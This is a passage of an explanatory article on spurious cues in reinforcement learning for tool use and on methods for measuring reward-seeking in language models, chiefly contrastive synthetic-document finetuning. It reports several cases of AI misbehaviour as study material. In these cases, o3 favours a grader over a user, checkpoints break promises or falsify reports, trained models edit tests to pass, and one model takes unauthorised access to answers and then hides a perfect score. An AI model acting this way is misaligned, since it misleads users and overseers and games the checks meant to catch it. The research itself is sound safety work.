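| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappeared between 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest there is a threshold but leave open whether it holds for other tags or longer training. Each row comes from a single training run, and another run at 70% or 80% might have turned out differently. The 2.1 points at 50%, where the tag predicted nothing, give a rough idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

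In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here the tag kept its influence even when 20% of tagged questions were counterexamples. This may be partly because the counterexamples were weak. An agent that runs past a moved coin loses the reward, whereas a model that needlessly searches on a tagged maths problem loses no reward if it still answers correctly. Such a problem hardly counts as distinguishing under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition.

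### Penalising unnecessary calls

To make needless calls costly, Yang and colleagues added a tool-necessity reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary one cost 0.5:

```
total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × unnecessary calls
```

Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct and four contain one needless search. With the original reward, every advantage is zero. With the penalty, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, so the responses without a search get an advantage of about 1, those with a search get about −1, and training favours not searching. The size of the penalty makes no difference in this example, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

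The penalty worked on the behaviour the researchers measured. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three search tags, whether or not the prompt included the tag. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was 91.8% to 92.8%, higher than that of the models trained with tags but no penalty.

These results do not show that the models stopped relying on the tag. When a model almost never searches on maths problems, the difference between the tagged and untagged versions must be close to zero. The tag might still make a search more likely, but not by enough to cause one.

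The training questions give another reason for doubt. In these runs the tag appeared only on factual questions, so the model was never penalised for searching on a tagged maths problem. A model that searched whenever it saw the tag would have lost reward only when the judge rejected a search on a factual question. If the judge had approved all those searches, following the tag would have earned as much reward as reading the question.

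The judge probably rejected some of these searches. Its instructions defined a tool as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without it, and a competent model knows many facts. The penalty may therefore have discouraged searching in general, including on factual questions where this small model needed help. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3 lowers the expected reward once the judge rejects more than 60% of such searches. Yang and colleagues report the penalised models' results only for maths problems, so their search rate on factual questions is unknown.

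Other attempts to reduce tool use have had this side effect. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks that required them.

A better test would use factual questions for which the penalised model searches about half the time. If it searched more often with the tag than without it, the tag would still be influencing it. The analyst could also look at the model's logits, which are its scores for possible next tokens, because they can change without changing the model's choice.

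In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) measured such scores in Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a vector for tool calling. Subtracting this vector during longer conversations stopped only 36.7% of tool calls but lowered the average score for starting a call by 5.55, so counting calls alone would have missed part of the effect. For the penalised models, an analyst could compare the score for starting a search at the same point in a response, with and without the tag.

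A behaviour can also disappear under one prompt and remain under another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles whose scoring program the model could cheat. Every training prompt ended with an added promise that the test would pass, and the model cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed the promise for testing, the cheating almost stopped. Someone who tested the model only without the promise would have concluded that it did not cheat.

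### How far to trust the results

Yang and colleagues trained one model per condition, with a single random seed. Still, several runs support the main finding, because the needless searches appeared with three different search tags and again when the correlation was 90% and 80%. Web index had the largest effect on GSM8K and answer format had the largest on DeepMath, but these rankings are less certain because a different seed might have reversed either one.

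All the models started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and trained for only 30 steps. A larger model might be better at recognising that a maths problem needs no search, or quicker to learn what the tag predicts, but the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Most of the tags were also artificial, and labels that stand out may be easier to learn than the subtler patterns in ordinary training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that explicit tags made it easier for a language model to learn a misleading correlation, though this was in supervised training on example answers. The answer-format tag is more realistic because developers put answer-format instructions in training prompts.

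Real prompts also contain cues that nobody planted, such as the order in which tools are listed. When Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered a Qwen2.5-7B model two identical tools, it correctly used the one listed first in 76.7% of cases and the other in none. They therefore tested every pair of tools in both orders before measuring the effect of other changes. The layout of a prompt can also become a cue. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play text games, with five seeds. Models trained on one prompt layout did much worse when given the same information in another.

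Using a judge raises a different problem, because whether a call is necessary depends on the model making it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, instead let each model attempt each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. By this standard, the four models they tested needed tools for different questions, and on arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' decisions about whether to call a tool were wrong. Yang and colleagues' judge did not consider what the seven-billion-parameter model could do alone, so it may have penalised searches that this model needed. A developer could avoid this by running the model without tools before training and using its failures to decide which calls to penalise, but would need to repeat this as the model improved.

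## Testing whether a language model acts on what it believes is rewarded

An analyst can test the effect of a tag in a prompt by adding or deleting it. A model's belief about its grader is harder to manipulate, because it is stored in the model's weights and may influence its behaviour even when the prompt contains nothing about grading. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, further train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then measure how differently the copies behave.

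### Why a grader-pleasing model is hard to spot

Suppose a user asks for a program, and the grader runs tests to check that it works. A model that serves the user writes working code, and so does a model that only tries to pass the tests. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, the two models give the same answers and earn the same reward.

Moving the coin in some training levels helped in CoinRun, but the similar remedy of adding new tasks doesn't work on a model that follows its grader. The grader determines the reward, so on any task, a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will score at least as well as one that serves the user.

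The two models differ when the grader's preferences conflict with the user's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. o3 reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

The researchers use "grader" broadly, to include a process that monitors a model after release. Their definition of reward-seeking covers a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of task, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

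### Stating the preference in the prompt

The easiest test would be to write a conflict into the prompt. The analyst states that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, swaps the preferences in a second prompt, and compares the code. However, a model may not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks. It may also recognise the conflict as a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants. In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasoned, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

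Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt version on checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved during training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Both an early and a late checkpoint tended to use the grader's preferred style, so the test could detect reward-seeking, but it could not reliably show which checkpoint sought reward more. When the conflict was in the user's message, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the early checkpoint's style by 56 percentage points and the late one's by 69. When the grader opposed OpenAI's leadership instead, the figures were 50 and 48. When the conflict was in the system or developer message, which has more authority than the user's, the early checkpoint responded more strongly in both cases.

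GPT-5.5 was even less stable. When the user's message contained the conflict, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two pairings. After the researchers added a line naming the task "subtle_bug", it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

The researchers reject the prompt version for comparing checkpoints partly because it doesn't show the increase in reward-seeking that they expected and found with their finetuning method. That reason is weak by itself, since a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong. GPT-5.5's reversal is better evidence against the prompt version, because the added line had nothing to do with anyone's preferences. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any preference in a prompt.

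### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If training has already given the model the belief, the test prompt can be an ordinary request for code. One way to train in a belief is synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents set in an invented world where some claim is true. The model under test then learns to predict their text, as it did with web pages in its original training. For each claim, Højmark and colleagues wrote a description of such a world and had a language model extract its facts and expand them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers, totalling about 10 million tokens.

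The documents described what four authorities wanted, an authority being any party whose preferences might govern the model's behaviour.

| Authority | How the documents present its preference |
|---|---|
| Grader | OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to this style |
| Users | Developers who use AI coding tools prefer this style |
| OpenAI's leadership | Company policy requires this style |
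| EU law | An invented regulation requires this style |

EU law was a control, because a model has little reason to think about it when writing code.

The preferences concerned three features of programs in the language Python. One was whether the model builds a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop:

```
List comprehension:   squares = [n * n for n in numbers]

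For-loop:             squares = []
                      for n in numbers:
                          squares.append(n * n)
```

The other features were whether the model puts text in single or double quotation marks, and whether its code catches errors and continues or stops as soon as one occurs. The researchers chose these features because they have no correct answer and come up in many programming tasks.

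None of the documents showed an AI model adopting a style, because the model under test might have imitated that model. An earlier Anthropic experiment also trained models on two opposed sets of documents, but one set described Anthropic's own model, Claude, as driven to maximise reward, so a model trained on it might have copied the Claude in the documents. That set was also about 60% larger than the other, whereas Højmark and colleagues matched the length of their sets to within about 500 tokens.

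Finetuning raises the same worry as retraining the maze agent, because it produces a different model. Comparing two finetuned copies helps, because side effects that are equal in both cancel out. The researchers still have to assume that finetuning changed only the intended beliefs. They acknowledge that they did not check this broadly by comparing the original and finetuned models on unrelated prompts.

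### Belief transfer

In early experiments, each copy learned about only one authority. If a model wrote more list comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it seemed to be reward-seeking. But a model that serves users might have inferred that users also like a style that the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer: a new belief about what one authority wants changes the model's beliefs about what another wants. The belief can then affect the model's style by two routes:

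```
belief about grader → style                         reward-seeking
belief about grader → belief about users → style    belief transfer
```

The single-authority test failed because of belief transfer, in which a model infers one authority's preferences from another's. The researchers had trained each model to please a known authority, to check whether the test identified that authority, but each model changed its style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an EU regulation favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote list comprehensions to please leadership.

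Contrastive synthetic document finetuning therefore teaches each copy that the grader and users have opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. A copy that follows the grader is going against what it has learned about users, so its beliefs about users cannot explain its choice. Pushing the agent to the opposite wall ruled out its position as an explanation in the same way.

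Setting the grader against another authority rules out only that authority as the reason a model follows the grader. If the documents set the grader against users, the model can still infer that OpenAI's leadership agrees with the grader, so a model that serves leadership could still look like a reward-seeker. The analyst therefore also has to set the grader against leadership. Højmark and colleagues tested all six pairings of the four authorities.

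### The log-odds gap

Let R be the share of a copy's responses that use style f, estimated with a flat prior. For the grader and users, the gap is

```
gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite)
    − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds make styles with different starting rates easier to compare, because a model that already uses a style 95% of the time can raise that rate by only five percentage points, however strongly it responds.

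Højmark and colleagues also used the method to test honesty. They wrote documents about situations in which a constraint blocks a task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

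| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The log-odds gaps are:

```
Late:    ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31  ≈ 4.2
Early:   ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.7
```

Changing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint (95% interval roughly 40 to 110) and about 2 in the early one (roughly 1.5 to 3), with about 300 runs per condition. The early checkpoint's interval excludes 1, so the beliefs probably influenced that checkpoint too. The intervals account for chance differences between runs, but not for differences that might appear if the researchers repeated the finetuning.

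The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it had before any finetuning, so the experiment doesn't show that this belief made it less honest. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed much more. It usually kept its promise even though it had also learned that leadership preferred completion, so its good behaviour seems to have depended on its beliefs about the grader.

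In the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty and promise-keeping in general. If this effect was equal in log-odds for both copies, it cancels out of the gap between them, but it may not have been equal. Researchers could measure the general effect by training a third copy on documents that discuss honesty without stating what any authority wants.

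In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. However, the researchers used the same finetuned copies for both tasks, so an accident of the finetuning could have affected both results.

### What a gap can hide

The gap compares the influence of two authorities, so it does not measure the grader's influence alone. To see why, suppose that each belief shifts the log-odds of style f by a fixed amount. The grader's preference adds g if it favours f and subtracts g if it favours the opposite, the users' preference does the same with u, and b is the starting point:

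```
grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite:   b + g − u
grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f:   b − g + u
gap = 2(g − u)
```

A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that both influence it equally. A growing gap could mean that the grader's influence has risen or that the users' influence has fallen.

Other pairings help separate these explanations. If e is the influence of EU law, the gap between users and EU law is 2(u − e), so a fall in the users' influence alone would change that gap. But if users, leadership and EU law all lost influence equally, every gap involving the grader would grow and the other gaps would stay the same.

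Two more copies would solve this problem by completing the two-by-two design. In one, the grader and users would both prefer f, and in the other, both would prefer the opposite. The difference between these copies is 2(g + u). Adding it to the original gap gives 4g, which depends only on the grader.

### Testing the method on models with a known authority

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. For each version, they told the model to favour one authority in tasks where pleasing each of the three required different behaviour, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim, and trained it on the results. When asked directly, the three versions named the intended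 authority 99%, 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

On short Python tasks, contrastive finetuning identified the right authority for all three models. For example, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the grader-pleasing model's use of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method worked less well on the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three other coding tests.

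The researchers blame the user-pleasing model's training, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version was the least successful of the three even before contrastive finetuning. Training moved its gap towards users in all four tests, but an analyst who knew nothing about that training would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the gap in three of them. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another therefore seems more trustworthy than the sign of a single gap.

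These models were probably easier to diagnose than naturally trained models, because their training examples contained explicit reasoning about pleasing an authority. The researchers warn that this small amount of training may have taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

To test whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues measured it at four checkpoints of the o3 run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairings, three coding features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task, ten of which involved an ethical or safety conflict, such as a request to write a program while under pressure to falsify a report.

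On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98).

The results were less uniform across individual tasks. On short Python tasks and the task with the promise, all three gaps involving the grader almost certainly grew. On multi-step programming exercises, the probabilities that these gaps grew were only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

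The probabilities account for chance variation between responses but not between finetuning runs, because the researchers finetuned only one copy per condition. They repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method. The rate of list comprehensions varied only from 82% to 86%, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

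The trend also comes from a single training run, so o3, like agent A, is only one data point about what such training usually does.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained independently, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Redwood used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both models learned to edit the tests that checked their code instead of solving the problem.

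| Model | Gap towards the grader before cheating training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are differences in the rate of list comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three authorities that opposed the grader. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had not simply learned a narrow trick that the finetuning triggered. The difference between the two models matched Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had become more reward-seeking.

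This is stronger evidence for the method than the results from the three models trained to please an authority, because reinforcement learning produced the behaviour and nobody taught these models to discuss authorities. It does not show that every model that cheats is reward-seeking, since a model could learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without representing its grader. Kimi K2.5's results also varied more between tasks. OpenAI did not develop that model, so the documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may have had little relevance to it.

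### Beliefs that do not come to mind

A model can answer questions about an implanted belief correctly and still fail to recall it while writing code. When Højmark and colleagues asked the o3 checkpoints directly, early and late ones recalled the grader's preference equally well. But in coding tasks, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the implanted preferences more often. Among the longest responses to the ten tasks with ethical or safety conflicts, the share mentioning them rose from about 1% to 11%.

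In the four original coding tests, nearly all such mentions concerned the grader, which weakens the defence against belief transfer. Giving users and the grader opposing preferences rules out an effect through users only if the model considers both. The paper includes a response in which the late checkpoint recalled that the grader prefers single quotation marks but not that leadership prefers double ones, and used single marks. It may have followed the grader without realising that anyone objected.

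The researchers repeated their analysis using only responses that correctly recalled at least one preference and made no mistakes about either one. The average gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each pairing. But responses that recalled only the grader's preference passed this filter, so the analysis did not isolate cases in which the model weighed both preferences. The filter also kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten added tasks. Because recall happens after finetuning and may depend on the model's existing tendencies, the remaining early and late responses may not be comparable.

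Højmark and colleagues argue that uneven recall partly results from what a model is trying to please. Their leadership-pleasing model recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time after training on both sets of documents, but 100% after training on the EU documents alone. The model could learn the belief, so the documents about leadership must have interfered. On this view, thinking first of the grader is a form of reward-seeking.

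That interpretation is reasonable under their definition, but it leaves open whether the model would follow the grader when the user has said what they want. To test this, an analyst could implant only the belief about the grader and have every test prompt ask for a loop. The request is ordinary, so it should not look like a test, and the model would not have to guess what the user wants. If a copy that believes the grader rewards list comprehensions then behaved differently from one that believes it rewards loops, the difference would be hard to explain by the model assuming that the user wants whatever the grader rewards.

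Before interpreting a small gap, an analyst should also check that finetuning implanted the belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests implanted beliefs in eight ways, including direct questions, questions about what the belief implies, practical tasks, and a debate. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. A gap near zero on an unfamiliar model could therefore mean that the finetuning failed.

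### Other reasons for caution

The documents about one authority may be more persuasive than those about another, even though they were matched. One grader document excerpted in the paper describes list comprehensions as a sign of expertise and claims that code using them passes 96% of quality checks. A model that was only trying to write good code might treat this as evidence that list comprehensions are better, and so appear to side with the grader.

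Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between documents cannot explain changes between the o3 checkpoints, because all the checkpoints trained on the same documents. This holds only if the checkpoints respond to those differences in the same way. More training on code, for example, could have made the late checkpoint more sensitive to claims about code quality. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for all four authorities, so there was no sign that grader documents had become relatively more believable. The researchers also suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely connected with coding, but they have not yet done so.

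The results cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, whereas the researchers worry most about long projects such as automated AI research. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how a released model would behave. A commenter on LessWrong, where Højmark and colleagues also discussed the work, expected models to put leadership's preferences first after safety training. They added that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an unusual preference for leadership.

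OpenAI's involvement made the o3 experiments possible, but outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to repeat the measurements on the same checkpoints. Experiments on the original gpt-oss-120b are easier to repeat because its weights are public. OpenAI employees helped to write the paper, and one of them carried out most of the training. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so they are unlikely to result from a wish to present its model favourably.

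### Evidence from reasoning and activations

Models sometimes write about their graders in the reasoning that precedes an answer. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of responses from the o3 checkpoints, and actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

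Written reasoning can reveal a motive that nobody thought to test for, which a finetuning experiment with preselected beliefs cannot do. But it is a poor measure of how much that motive affects behaviour. The o3 checkpoints often considered several theories about what a test was for, which made it hard to tell which theory, if any, determined the final action. Models can also act on a belief without writing it down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's report on that model, makes this point about monitoring written reasoning and adds that the models judging the results came largely from the same family as the model under test.

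Activations can reveal some of what the written reasoning omits. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that in about 5% of episodes sampled from reinforcement learning, Opus 4.8's activations showed awareness of grading even though neither the prompt nor the response mentioned it. The article also reports Anthropic's view that the model's greater awareness of being tested did not affect its behaviour. Awareness alone is not reward-seeking, because a model can know that a grader exists and still do what the user wants.

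Højmark and colleagues summarise experiments on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, that come closer to a causal test. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for reward, and this distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

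The steering result shows that changing this representation can affect behaviour, which neither written reasoning nor a probe can establish. It does not show that the model would follow the grader over the user if the two conflicted. Steering might have damaged unrelated abilities or removed information the model used to work out the task's requirements, and either would reduce its reward. On OpenAI's blog, Højmark and colleagues accordingly describe Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

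An analyst with access to a model's activations could combine the two methods. The analyst would give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, then steer both away from the grader representation. If the belief affects behaviour through that representation, the difference between the copies' behaviour should shrink while their code continues to work. Steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction would test whether any disturbance has the same effect.
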